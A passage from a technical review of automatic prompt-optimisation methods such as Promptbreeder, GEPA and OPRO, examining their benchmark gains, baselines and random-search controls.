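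Yang and colleagues then tested both methods on judging sentences about sports, using seed prompts that named the task. This time the differential version of EvoPrompt found better prompts than its seeds, but improved less steadily than OPRO. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EvoPrompt, because Guo and colleagues designed it to start from a whole population of good hand-written prompts. Still, the results show that EvoPrompt mostly refines knowledge people put into the starting prompts.

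### Promptbreeder's units and tournaments

Promptbreeder, from Google DeepMind, also evolves a population, but it evolves both the prompts and the instructions for changing them. Each member is a unit with two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The scorer model is given the question with the first task-prompt and writes out some working. It is then given that working with the second task-prompt and produces the final answer. If a user wants worked examples, the unit also contains a few of the model's own solutions that led to correct answers.

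A user supplies only a short description of the problem, which for GSM8K was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." To create the first task-prompts, the program joins this description to a mutation-prompt and a "thinking style", such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?", and has the model write a new instruction. It picks both at random from fixed lists of 56 mutation-prompts and 39 thinking styles. The resulting instructions range widely, from a sensible suggestion to turn the words into equations to "Do NOT use words to write your answer."

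Fernando and colleagues used a population of 50 units. Evolution proceeds by binary tournament:

1. The program draws two units at random.
2. It scores each by its accuracy on 100 random training questions, which gives its fitness.
3. It copies the unit with the higher fitness, mutates the copy and overwrites the loser with it.

A run lasted until fitness stopped rising, generally after 1,000 to 2,000 fitness evaluations. These evaluations used 100,000 to 200,000 questions in total, with two responses per question, so the amount of computation is of the same order as OPRO's on GSM8K.

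A batch of 100 questions gives a noisy measure of accuracy. If one unit has a true accuracy of 80% and another 76%, and each is scored on its own random batch, the better one wins only about three times in four. Evolution can still work despite such errors because good prompts tend to win over many tournaments. Noise affects the final choice more, since Fernando and colleagues took the unit with the highest fitness from the whole run.

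### Nine ways to mutate a unit

After each tournament, the program picks one operator at random to change the winner's copy. Fernando and colleagues count nine operators in five classes:

| Class | How it makes a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model writes a fresh hint from the problem description alone, or rewrites one task-prompt as the mutation-prompt directs. |
| Estimation of distribution | The model continues a list of task-prompts. The list holds the current population in random order, the current population in order of fitness, or the past champions in the unit's own ancestry. |
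| Hypermutation | The model writes a new mutation-prompt, either from the problem description and a thinking style or by improving the old one. The program then applies it to the task-prompt. |
| Lamarckian mutation | The model reads working that led to a correct answer and guesses the instruction behind it, as in APE. |
| Crossover and shuffling | The program sometimes swaps in a task-prompt from another unit, and replaces some of the worked examples if the unit has any. |

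Writing *P* for a task-prompt, *M* for a mutation-prompt and *H* for a fixed request to improve a mutation-prompt, the central idea is

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

where the plus sign means joining two texts. Useful mutation-prompts should spread, because they stay attached to the task-prompts they helped to create. Fernando and colleagues therefore describe the method as self-referential, since it improves the way it makes improvements.

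The lists of task-prompts resemble OPRO's but leave out the scores, because in early trials the model did not seem to understand fitness values and merely copied entries from the list. Yang and colleagues had found that scores helped in OPRO. For the version ordered by fitness, Fernando and colleagues sorted the list from worst to best but labelled it as best to worst, because otherwise the model's output was too similar to the last entry.

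### Results on PaLM 2-L

The table gives Promptbreeder's test accuracy, in per cent, without worked examples. The hand-written column gives the accuracy of the better of two Plan-and-Solve prompts, which tell the model to make a plan and then carry it out. All the figures are for PaLM 2-L.

| Benchmark | Hand-written | APE | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.5 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, five options) | 40.2 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
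| MultiArith | 97.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq | 94.7 | 82.2 | 96.4 |
| AddSub | 74.4 | 72.2 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP | 86.3 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 50.1 | 38.4 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 77.9 | 67.3 | 85.4 |

Promptbreeder scores highest in every row, on average about 9 points above the better of the other two. Its winning prompt on GSM8K was the single word "SOLUTION", followed by a stray quotation mark. This prompt scored 83.9%, which is 3.7 points, or about 49 questions, more than OPRO's "Take a deep breath" (80.2%).

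However, the two systems were not tested under the same conditions. For the APE column, Fernando and colleagues ran a single published phrase on every benchmark instead of running a new APE search for each one. They give only a GSM8K figure for OPRO, which is identical to the one in Yang and colleagues' paper and probably comes from there. The test set-up can change scores a great deal. With the same model, APE's phrase scored 77.9% on GSM8K in Fernando and colleagues' tests and 58.8% in Yang and colleagues'. A lead of 3.7 points is weak evidence that one search is better when the same phrase can differ by 19 points between set-ups.

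Many of the other comparison figures in the paper come from a different model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Fernando and colleagues copied them from the Plan-and-Solve paper and marked them with brackets. They include GSM8K scores of 56.4% for Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step." and 58.4% for worked examples with reasoning. Promptbreeder scored 83.5% with worked examples, 25 points higher than the copied figure, but that gap reflects both the prompts and the difference in models. For PaLM 2-L, the model Promptbreeder used, Yang and colleagues report 71.8% with Kojima's phrase and about 80% with worked examples. Promptbreeder's gains over those figures are about 12 and 4 points.

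Part of the gain on the multiple-choice and yes-or-no sets may also come from format. On StrategyQA, APE's phrase scored 38.4%, well below what guessing would give, so many responses probably never reached a clear yes or no. Promptbreeder's winning prompt for that set ends with "Next, answer yes or no." Its second task-prompt for AQuA-RAT lists the option letters, which neither APE's phrase nor the Plan-and-Solve prompts do. Response length could also have mattered, because Fernando and colleagues capped the length of the working, and several of the solutions they print stop mid-calculation. If the hand-written prompts ran under the same cap, asking for a plan first would have used up space that "SOLUTION" leaves free.

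Some winning prompts describe the wrong task. The prompt for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, begins "Solve the multiple choice math word problem", because the problem description contained the same mistake. It still scored 85.4%. When a unit included worked examples, the instructions often became nonsensical. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, the best unit scored 93.7% with "08-02-2013 - 09-02-2013" as its first task-prompt. Fernando and colleagues conclude that in such cases the examples matter much more than the instructions.

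Detailed instructions helped most clearly in detecting hate speech. The plain prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech" scored 80%, while two long evolved prompts with definitions and criteria scored 89%.

### Does the self-improvement help?

Fernando and colleagues tested Promptbreeder's components by removing one at a time in smaller runs, with ten units and 200 fitness evaluations. Removing a component nearly always lowered fitness at equivalent points in the run. Fitness fell most when they replaced the varied initial task-prompts with the plain problem description. Much of Promptbreeder's benefit therefore comes from the diversity of its initial prompts, before any evolution.

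They also ran the hate-speech task with only the description "Solve the Problem", so the model had to work out what the problem was. The full method reached 81.6% accuracy. Removing the Lamarckian operator lowered this to 64.6%, since the correct solutions it draws on were the best remaining evidence of what the task was. Keeping the operator but removing both the varied first prompts and the changes to mutation-prompts gave 68.7%.

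The evidence for self-improvement is mixed. On GSM8K, hypermutation from the problem description produced a fitter unit 42% of the time, more than any other operator. The rate was 26% for lineage lists, 12% for direct mutation and 6% for Lamarckian mutation. But an exact copy of the parent, scored on a new batch of 100 questions, would also beat the parent's score nearly half the time unless that score had been lucky. Most mutations therefore make a prompt worse, and some of the apparent improvements are noise.

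The most successful mutation-prompt in a GSM8K run was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction". This is almost word for word the fixed request that Fernando and colleagues had written for improving mutation-prompts, so the run had produced nothing better than their own sentence. In the GSM8K ablation, the search did better when every unit started with that sentence than when the program drew mutation-prompts at random from the list.

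### Rewriting from written feedback

A score doesn't show the optimiser model why a prompt failed, so another group of methods has a language model examine the failures and comment on them. In ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues introduced in 2023 and also call APO, the model reads questions that the scorer model got wrong, describes what is wrong with the prompt, and edits the prompt to fix it. The program keeps several of the best prompts at each step and continues from all of them. Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a "gradient", after the signal that engineers use to adjust a model's weights. Later researchers have tested this analogy.

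Guo and colleagues started ProTeGi from the best hand-written prompt and tested it on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. It scored 70.6%, the same as EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm version and 5 points below its differential evolution version. On three review datasets, ProTeGi did about as well as the other methods, which all scored near the ceiling.

TextGrad extends the idea to programs that call a language model several times. It uses a comment on the final answer to generate a comment on the step before it, and so on back to each prompt, much as training a neural network passes an error signal back through its layers.

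MIPROv2, a common baseline for such programs, searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, without using criticism. It generates candidate instructions for each step of the program and takes the worked examples from the program's own successful runs. It then tries combinations, using a statistical model of which choices have gone with high scores to decide what to try next.

### How GEPA learns from a trace

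Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GEPA*, combine written feedback with an evolving pool of candidates. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. A candidate here is a whole program with one or more prompts. One for checking claims against Wikipedia, for instance, has separate prompts for writing search queries and for summarising the articles it finds. GEPA repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

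1. It draws a candidate from the pool and picks one of its prompts to change.
2. It runs the candidate on three training questions and records the trace, which includes the model's reasoning, its use of tools and what the tools returned.
3. A feedback function scores each run and adds a comment. For the Wikipedia program, it lists the relevant articles that the search found and those it missed.
4. The optimiser model reads the current prompt, the traces and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
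5. GEPA reruns the program on the same three questions. If the new prompt does better, GEPA scores it on the validation questions and adds the new candidate to the pool.

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reprints the opening lines of GEPA's meta-prompt for step 4. The meta-prompt instructs the optimiser model to infer a detailed description of the task. It also instructs the model to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the ..." and include it in the instruction. The stated reason is that the scorer model may not have this information later. GEPA therefore deliberately moves knowledge from the training questions and feedback into the prompt. Some of the gain can come from this added knowledge rather than from ability the scorer model already had.

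One experiment, on writing code for a specialised AMD chip, was designed to add knowledge through the prompt. The feedback function looked up passages in technical manuals that matched each error message. With ten attempts per task and no help, GPT-4o's code used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. A single prompt from GEPA raised this to 26.85%, even though the model had no access to the manuals while writing the code. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of a reasonable prompt, this is closer to giving the model a dictionary than to revealing a hidden skill.

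### Keeping specialists in the pool

GEPA keeps every candidate prompt that has the best score on at least one validation question, instead of always choosing the candidate with the best average score. Agrawal and colleagues found that choosing by average often gets the search stuck, because it keeps refining one idea after the scores have stopped improving.

GEPA picks parent prompts from a Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate matches on every question and beats on at least one. Suppose candidate A answers questions 1 and 2 correctly, B answers only question 3, and C answers only question 1. A has the best average, but B stays in the pool because no other candidate answers question 3. GEPA drops C because A answers question 1 as well as question 2. It then draws the next parent at random, with A twice as likely as B because A leads on twice as many questions.

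This rule raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, by 12.4 points over the unoptimised program on four benchmarks. Always taking the best candidate raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the top four raised it by 5.1. The rest of the procedure was the same in all three cases, so the selection rule accounts for about half of GEPA's gain on these benchmarks.

GEPA can also merge two candidates, but only if they share an ancestor, have both improved on it and have changed different prompts. If one candidate has a new prompt that improves the search queries and the other has one that improves the summaries, the merged program uses both. Unlike EvoPrompt's crossover, merging never combines the wording of two prompts.

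### GEPA's gains and their baselines

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks. HotpotQA and HoVer require a program to gather facts from several Wikipedia articles. IFBench tests whether a response follows precise rules about its form. PUPA tests whether a program can get help from an outside model without revealing private information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain mathematics problems. The table shows the average score across all six benchmarks, as reported in the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026.

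| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised program | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.9 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points over the unoptimised program on Qwen3 8B and 12.2 on GPT-4.1 mini. It beat MIPROv2, which had about the same budget, by 7.0 and 6.6 points respectively. Merging helped slightly on GPT-4.1 mini but hurt on Qwen3 8B, where it lowered the IFBench score from 38.6% to 28.2%, below that of the unoptimised program. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that merging came at the wrong time in the search.

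The averages again depend heavily on a few benchmarks. On GPT-4.1 mini, the HotpotQA score rose from 38% to 69%, which accounts for more than 40% of the total gain. Scores on IFBench, HoVer and LiveBench-Math each rose by 5 or 6 points. The baseline is also fairly easy to beat, since the unoptimised programs use short default instructions. One of the PUPA instructions, for example, begins by simply asking the model to turn a private query into a privacy-preserving one. Nobody tested how much an expert could have improved these instructions with a few hours' work.

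The GEPA paper's abstract highlights a 12-point lead over MIPROv2 on AIME-2025. That figure comes from Qwen3 8B, where GEPA scored 32.0% and MIPROv2 scored 20.0%, which was worse than the unoptimised program's 27.3%. GEPA therefore improved on the unoptimised program by 4.7 points, or seven more correct answers out of 150, since the model attempted each of the 30 problems five times.

MIPROv2 also had less information than GEPA, because it doesn't use the written feedback. TextGrad received the same feedback as GEPA and had a similar budget, but scored 6.1 points lower. That comparison is better evidence for GEPA's search procedure than the one with MIPROv2. It suggests that results depend on how a method chooses what to improve next, as well as on good feedback.

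The paper's title says that GEPA can outperform reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each question and trains the model towards the better ones. GRPO ran each program 24,000 times per benchmark, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 runs. GEPA still scored higher on five of the six benchmarks, by 19 points on HotpotQA and by less than 1 point on LiveBench-Math. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, with 38.0% against 32.0%.

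This is strong evidence that prompt search makes better use of a small number of runs, but weaker evidence about what training can achieve. GRPO learned from scores alone, had a fixed budget and, in the main comparison, adjusted only a small set of added weights. When Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, GEPA led by a similar margin.

GEPA has also been run in reverse, to find an instruction that makes a model fail. GPT-5 mini solved 76% of the AIME-2025 problems with a plain prompt and 10% with the one GEPA found. The new prompt stated the same task and added some trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. Most of the responses to it ended with the literal placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. A prompt can therefore lower a score by 66 points mainly by changing the form of the answer, and a gain of that size could have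 the same cause.

### A fault that reflection does not find

Written feedback helps only if the optimiser model can work out the cause of a failure from it. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, found a case where it could not. They ran GEPA on GSM8K from its official seed prompt, with Qwen3-4B as the scorer model and Qwen3-8B as the optimiser model. Accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%, or about 136 fewer correct answers on the 1,319 test questions.

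The seed prompt required two labelled fields, "final_answer" followed by "solution_pad". Because a language model writes from left to right, it wrote its answer before any working. In one example, the model answers 8 to a problem about two bags of three apples and then writes "2 x 3 = 8" to justify it. Wei and colleagues had already shown with LaMDA 137B that reasoning placed after the answer gives no benefit. When Liu and colleagues swapped the two fields, the seed prompt scored 85.59% without any search.

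GEPA never made that swap. It gave the optimiser model wrong answers alongside faulty arithmetic, and the model responded with advice to work step by step, check each calculation and explain the reasoning. None of this could help while the answer still came first. Liu and colleagues sorted the causes that the optimiser model had proposed, and none concerned the order of the fields. Using GPT-4o-mini as the optimiser model avoided the loss, with a final accuracy of 23.43%, but it did not find the fault either.

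The drop is odd because GEPA keeps its seed prompt in the pool and returns the candidate with the best validation score. The final prompt must have scored at least as well as the seed on the validation questions, which suggests that there were too few questions to detect a ten-point difference.

A one-sentence seed prompt with no fields did little better, scoring 20.67% before GEPA and 21.68% after. GEPA raised the repaired seed's score by 0.9 points, to 86.53%. In all three cases the final score depended almost entirely on the seed. Someone who had seen only the result from the defective seed would have put Qwen3-4B's ability at school arithmetic below 15%, but the model scored above 85% after one small edit to that seed.

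Liu and colleagues propose VISTA, which reached 87.57% accuracy from the defective seed. It works from a list of common faults and tests a separate fix for each suspected one. Accuracy dropped to 22.97% when the optimiser model had to suggest every possible fault itself. People had compiled the list from known failures, so VISTA succeeded largely because someone had already identified this kind of fault.

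GEPA can improve even a weak seed prompt substantially. *ESPO* (2026) started several methods from deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets. The prompts averaged 31.12% unchanged and 70.91% after GEPA rewrote them. The paper's own method, ESPO, reached 74.67%. Adding worked examples without changing the instruction gave 29.65%, slightly below the starting average.

The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the fault is visible in the responses. One of the weak prompts included an instruction to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. The resulting errors are all in the same direction, and the optimiser model has access to both the errors and the sentence that caused them. With the reversed fields, every response looks like poor arithmetic, and the instruction at fault looks like harmless formatting.

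## Random search as a control

A prompt search can find a better prompt by trying many and keeping the best, and by using earlier results to guide what it writes next. OPRO's scored lists, Promptbreeder's mutations and GEPA's written feedback are all meant to provide this guidance. But most papers compare the winning prompt with a hand-written one that got a single try. This comparison can't show whether the guidance helped, because trying enough prompts blindly can also find a good one. If one in 100 blindly written prompts truly beats the baseline, a program that tries 160 of them has an 80% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰) of trying at least one that does.

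The control for this is a search without guidance. It scores the same number of candidates on the same questions and picks the winner in the same way, but the scores have no influence on which candidates it tries next. The gain over the baseline prompt *p*₀ then splits into two parts, all measured on test questions:

$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{S(p_{\text{blind}}) - S(p_0)}_{\text{trying many prompts}} + \underbrace{S(p_{\text{guided}}) - S(p_{\text{blind}})}_{\text{guidance}}$$

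The control needs the same budget as the optimiser because which method does better can depend on the budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found this for searches in which language models write programs. The control also needs the same information about the task. Otherwise the last term includes the value of that information as well as that of the guidance.

### Random strings in place of "Answer:"

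Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, ran a control of this kind on text classification. The scorer model reads one worked example, then a new text such as "This is a good movie." and a short string, and has to continue with the right label, here "positive". People usually write "Answer:" as the string. Lu's team replaced it with strings from three random sources:

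- tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from the model's vocabulary, such as "cancell BlakesteamappsGr"
- text that a language model wrote with no information about the task, such as "In December, I"
- text that a language model wrote after seeing three examples from the task

For each source, they generated 160 strings, scored them on 64 labelled texts and tested the best one. OPRO also got 160 tries, in 40 steps of four candidates, and started from "Answer:". The table shows average test accuracy, in per cent, on nine datasets. Its random strings come from the vocabulary.

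| Scorer model | "Answer:" | One random string | Best of 160 random strings | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5 | 46.9 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3 | 45.1 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 60.7 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 80.3 |

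On every model, a single random string did worse than "Answer:" but the best of 160 did better. Choosing the best string raised average accuracy across the seven models from 60.6% to 71.2%, compared with 71.4% for OPRO. Lu and colleagues report an average relative gain over "Answer:" of 10% for strings from the vocabulary and 12% for text from a language model, both of which differ from OPRO by less than 1%.

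Another version of OPRO used a meta-prompt containing only the scored list and three task examples. One of the random sources used the same meta-prompt without the list, so comparing the two isolates the list's effect. On the six open models, OPRO averaged 71.0% with the list, and the random source averaged 70.7% without it.

This is strong evidence that guidance added almost nothing in these experiments, but they were a hard test for OPRO. The same model wrote the strings and answered the questions, and a model as weak as GPT-2 probably can't learn much from a list of scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only one of the seven models that Yang and colleagues had used as an optimiser. With that model, random strings beat OPRO by 1.6 points, though over only two runs.

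EvoPrompt did slightly better against the same control. On the eighth model, Alpaca, its differential evolution version averaged 77.1% over seven datasets, compared with 76.0% for the best random source, which was text written after seeing task examples. The lead came from one dataset, on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where EvoPrompt was 13 points ahead. On the other six, the random strings were slightly better on average.

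The relative gains over "Answer:" also varied widely. Strings drawn from the vocabulary gained more than 22% on the two GPT-2 models, but only 1.8% to 3.4% on the three models with instruction training. The paper's best-known figure, an average chance of over 40% that a random string beats the human one, comes from one dataset of news topics and four small models. The chance ranged from 14% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 71% for GPT-2 XL. "Answer:" was a poor choice for GPT-2 XL on that dataset, where it gave 46.5% accuracy with four topics to choose from.

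The tasks limit what the experiment can show, because the model only has to produce a label. The string before the label probably works by shifting which label the model favours, and nonsense can do that as well as a sentence can. Lu's team also tried random strings on GSM8K with Mistral 7B and five worked examples. The best string averaged 47.3% over four runs, against 38.3% for Kojima's "Let's think step by step." However, they seem to have chosen and scored the strings on the same 64 questions, so luck could account for the whole difference. The average random string scored 37.8%, almost the same as Kojima's phrase, presumably because the worked examples already showed the model how to reason.

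### OPRO's own control

Yang and colleagues had tested OPRO against a control on GSM8K, with the opposite result. They had the optimiser model write 50 prompts in a single step. Its meta-prompt contained the usual request and sample questions, but only one earlier prompt, the seed "Let's solve the problem", with its score. None of the 50 beat the seed, which scored 60.8% on the test questions. The step-by-step search found "Let's do the math!" after five or six steps (the paper gives both numbers), which scored 76.3%. The 15.5-point gap is about 204 test questions, far too many for noise in the scores to explain.

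On the sports task, with text-bison as the scorer model, the best of 50 prompts scored 80.0%, and the search reached 84.5% by step 4. The difference is nine questions out of 200, so the search adds little.

The budgets on GSM8K were close to equal, since OPRO's six steps of eight prompts make 48 and the control used 50 replies. But OPRO draws three new sample questions at every step, so its optimiser model received up to 18 over those steps, while the control used a single meta-prompt. Fifty replies to one request are likely to resemble each other, and these must have been poor, because Kojima's phrase scores 71.8% on the same model, more than any of them. Some of the 15.5 points may therefore come from the greater variety of OPRO's meta-prompts. A fairer control would draw new sample questions for each batch and include a random selection of earlier prompts without their scores. The comparison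 also seems to rest on one run of each method, and OPRO's run had gained less than 3 points after two steps.

OPRO did worse when Yang and colleagues removed the scores from its list, which is better evidence for guidance. The contrast with the random strings is probably due to the task. A good prompt for PaLM 2-L on GSM8K has to get the model to write out its reasoning, and an arbitrary string rarely does that.

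### Choosing worked examples at random

Wan and colleagues applied random search to worked examples instead of instructions. The scorer model first answers the validation questions using the prompt "Let's think step by step.", and the program collects the correct responses, including their reasoning. It then draws 32 random sets of three responses, scores each set on the validation questions and keeps the best. The method needs no optimiser model and no human-written solutions.

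The researchers compared it with four instruction searches, each also limited to scoring 32 prompts. ProTeGi was the best of the four on text-bison, 5 points ahead of OPRO. The table gives average test accuracy, in per cent, on tasks from Big-Bench Hard.

| Method | text-bison | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed instruction alone | 60.3 | 63.1 | 75.1 |
| ProTeGi, no examples | 68.1 | 65.9 | 80.4 |
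| Seed with three random examples | 66.9 | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| Seed with the best of 32 random sets | 71.2 | 75.8 | 83.3 |
| Seed with examples from guided search | 72.9 | 75.8 | 82.4 |
| ProTeGi, then the best of 32 random sets | 75.9 | 78.3 | 84.5 |

Random search over examples beat ProTeGi on all three models, by 3 to 10 points. On text-bison it gained 10.9 points over the seed instruction. Adding any three correct examples gave 6.6 of those points, and choosing among 32 sets of examples gave the other 4.3. On PaLM 2 models, examples still beat instructions when Wan's team halved the budget for choosing examples.

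This comparison changes both what the program searches and how it searches, so it can't isolate the value of guidance. The fifth row of the table can, because guided and random search there choose from the same pool with the same budget. Guided search swaps one example in the best set so far for another. It beat random search by 1.8 points on text-bison, tied with it on Gemini 1.0 Pro and lost by 0.8 points on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

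Examples seem to work because the model copies their layout. On the puzzle about who is lying, the winning example takes the statements one per line and draws a conclusion after each, which raised accuracy from 55% to 97%. On tracking swapped objects, a similar example that updates everyone's partner after each swap raised accuracy from 38% to 86%. Wan and colleagues note that instruction searches often produce instructions with the same steps in words, but these have less effect. For recognising sarcasm, where reasoning is known not to help, the best examples gave only the answer. The model followed them even though the instruction was to proceed in stages, and accuracy rose from 73% to 87%.

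Some instruction searches improve a prompt partly by adding worked examples to it, though they aren't designed to. ProTeGi's optimiser model sometimes copies the failed questions it is given into the new instruction. One such prompt, for putting adjectives in the right order, scored 84.5%. The copied examples alone scored 80.5%, and the rest of the text alone scored 71.0%.

Searching for both instructions and examples still helps. ProTeGi followed by random search gave the highest scores in the table, though it used twice as many evaluations. When Wan's team divided the original 32 evaluations between instructions and examples, every split they tried scored higher than using all 32 on either one.

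Choosing examples helps less when there are few questions to compare them on. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams with small validation sets, three random examples raised text-bison's score from 65.8% to 72.1%, and the best of 32 sets of examples reached only 72.8%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that in some conditions random search found no better set and returned the original prompt.

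### Controls for newer methods

Chen (2026) built a control for GEPA in *Simplicity Goes Far*. An optimiser model repeatedly writes a prompt after seeing a few random training examples. The program scores each prompt on 15 to 50 validation questions and keeps the highest-scoring one. The optimiser model never sees a score, an error or an earlier prompt. On GPT-4.1 mini, this control averaged 61.1% over the six benchmarks from the GEPA paper, level with GEPA, while using 55% fewer runs.

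Although the two methods tied overall, their results differed widely between tasks. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, while the control did better on following precise instructions and protecting private information. The control also led on HoVer, but only after Chen saw a weak result with a small budget and raised the budget to 7,068 runs. Since the control got a larger budget where it needed one and the result comes from a single run, the experiment shows that blind search can come close to GEPA but does not establish that the two are equal.

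Chen's other experiment is cleaner. StablePrompt uses reinforcement learning to train the optimiser model on the scores of its prompts. Chen turned this training off and kept the rest of the method the same, using Google's small Gemma 7B as both the optimiser and the model being prompted. On six classification datasets, the untrained version scored 77.1% and the trained one 76.7%. Training raised scores by 1.8 points on MMLU, 2.3 on more open-ended tasks and 4.4 on a set of short text tasks. The untrained version closed the 4.4-point gap when it ran for 100 rounds instead of 30.

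Other comparisons keep the guidance but change its form. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran three searches with ten steps of three candidates each. One sampled rewrites at high temperature from the best prompt and a summary of its errors, one crossed and mutated prompts, and one had agents write code to diagnose the errors. No method won on all three benchmarks, and the scores on each were within 2 points of one another. On a benchmark that tests translating descriptions of financial formulas into code, the searches scored 85.5%, 85.5% and 86.5%, up from 67.5% before optimisation. Even the simplest search saw errors and built on the best prompt, so the result is little evidence of whether guidance itself helps. It does suggest that elaborate diagnosis adds little to a plain summary of errors.

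In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) limited five published methods, including OPRO, GEPA and MIPROv2, to 250 answers from the scorer model and found a similarly narrow spread. Average scores across seven benchmarks and five models ranged from 59.8% to 61.5%, compared with 59.0% for the seed prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." In 86% of its runs, GEPA used up its budget and returned the seed prompt unchanged. Without an unguided control, we can't tell whether even the best method's 2.5-point gain required guidance.

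More frequent guidance isn't necessarily better either. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) changed GEPA so that it writes several prompts before it uses any of their scores. With the same budget, most settings matched or beat the standard version. The best setting for each benchmark gained 3.2 points on LiveBench-Math, reaching 72.1%, and 11 points on HoVer, reaching 60.0%. These settings were chosen by test score, so the true gains are probably smaller. Still, if each round of learning were valuable, a search that learns from its results less often should have done worse.

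### When guidance is worth tens of points

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, found a much larger effect, and their experiment shows where it comes from. They compared a search in which the optimiser model starts again from the seed prompt in every round with one in which it rewrites the best prompt so far. Both searches show the model four of the current prompt's failures with the right answers, and both can score the same number of prompts, eight in most tasks. A third search gets no feedback. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, averaged over ten runs with GPT-4.1 mini.

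| Task | No feedback | Rewriting the seed | Rewriting the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing customer replies under unstated company policies | 5.6 | 29.4 | 98.1 |
| Sending requests to queues with unstated names | 0.0 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Labelling strings with unstated label names | 27.9 | 40.8 | 91.7 |
| Finding errors in translations (Big-Bench Hard) | 55.6 | 63.1 | 65.3 |
| Drawing conclusions from sentences with negation | 89.7 | 89.9 | 91.0 |

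In the top three tasks, building on the best prompt scored 42 to 69 points higher than rewriting the seed, and in the others it scored 1 or 2 points higher. The top three have rules that the scorer model can't guess, such as the exact name of a queue, and each round of failures reveals a few of them. Building on the best prompt keeps the rules found in earlier rounds, which are lost when the search returns to the seed. Giving the optimiser model a summary of every failure in each round helped the seed version but didn't close the gap. Yang and Shi designed these tasks with hidden rules, so the large gains show what guidance can do under favourable conditions.

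In the two lower tasks, the seed prompt already contained what the model needed to know, so there was little left to add. GEPA scored 63.3% on the translation task, about the same as repeated rewrites of the seed prompt did.

Most of the other controls fit this pattern. When the scorer model already has the information it needs, trying many prompts or examples and keeping the best usually recovers most of the gain. Guided search helps most when it has to gather facts from feedback and write them into the prompt, and such a gain is not evidence that the model already had the ability. OPRO's run on GSM8K is the main exception, because the prompt "Let's do the math!" contains no facts about the problems.

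## Baselines, selection noise and overfitting

Papers usually report the result of a prompt search as one number, the winning prompt's score minus a baseline score. A weak baseline, luck on the questions used to pick the winner, and overfitting to those questions all make that number larger.

### The same prompt against different baselines

OPRO's best prompt for PaLM 2-L on GSM8K scored 46.2 points higher than the empty string, 8.4 higher than "Let's think step by step." and about the same as worked examples with reasoning. The last two comparisons are more useful for deciding whether to run a search, because those baselines are available without one. The 46.2-point gain mostly reflects how badly PaLM 2-L did when nothing prompted it to reason.

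An expert's prompt is a more demanding baseline, and few papers on new search methods include one. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026) compares GEPA with expert prompts on three tasks from the translation industry, with roughly 1,000 test examples each. The table gives F1 scores for one of these tasks, detecting whether a translation contains an error. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model catches more real errors and raises fewer false alarms. The bare description is the short, unoptimised task statement that GEPA started from.

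| Scorer model | Bare description | GEPA | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA scored 0.11 higher than the bare description but slightly lower than the expert prompt. Across the five models, GEPA raised the average from 0.51 to 0.54, while the expert prompts averaged 0.61. The expert prompts' lead was statistically significant on three of the models.

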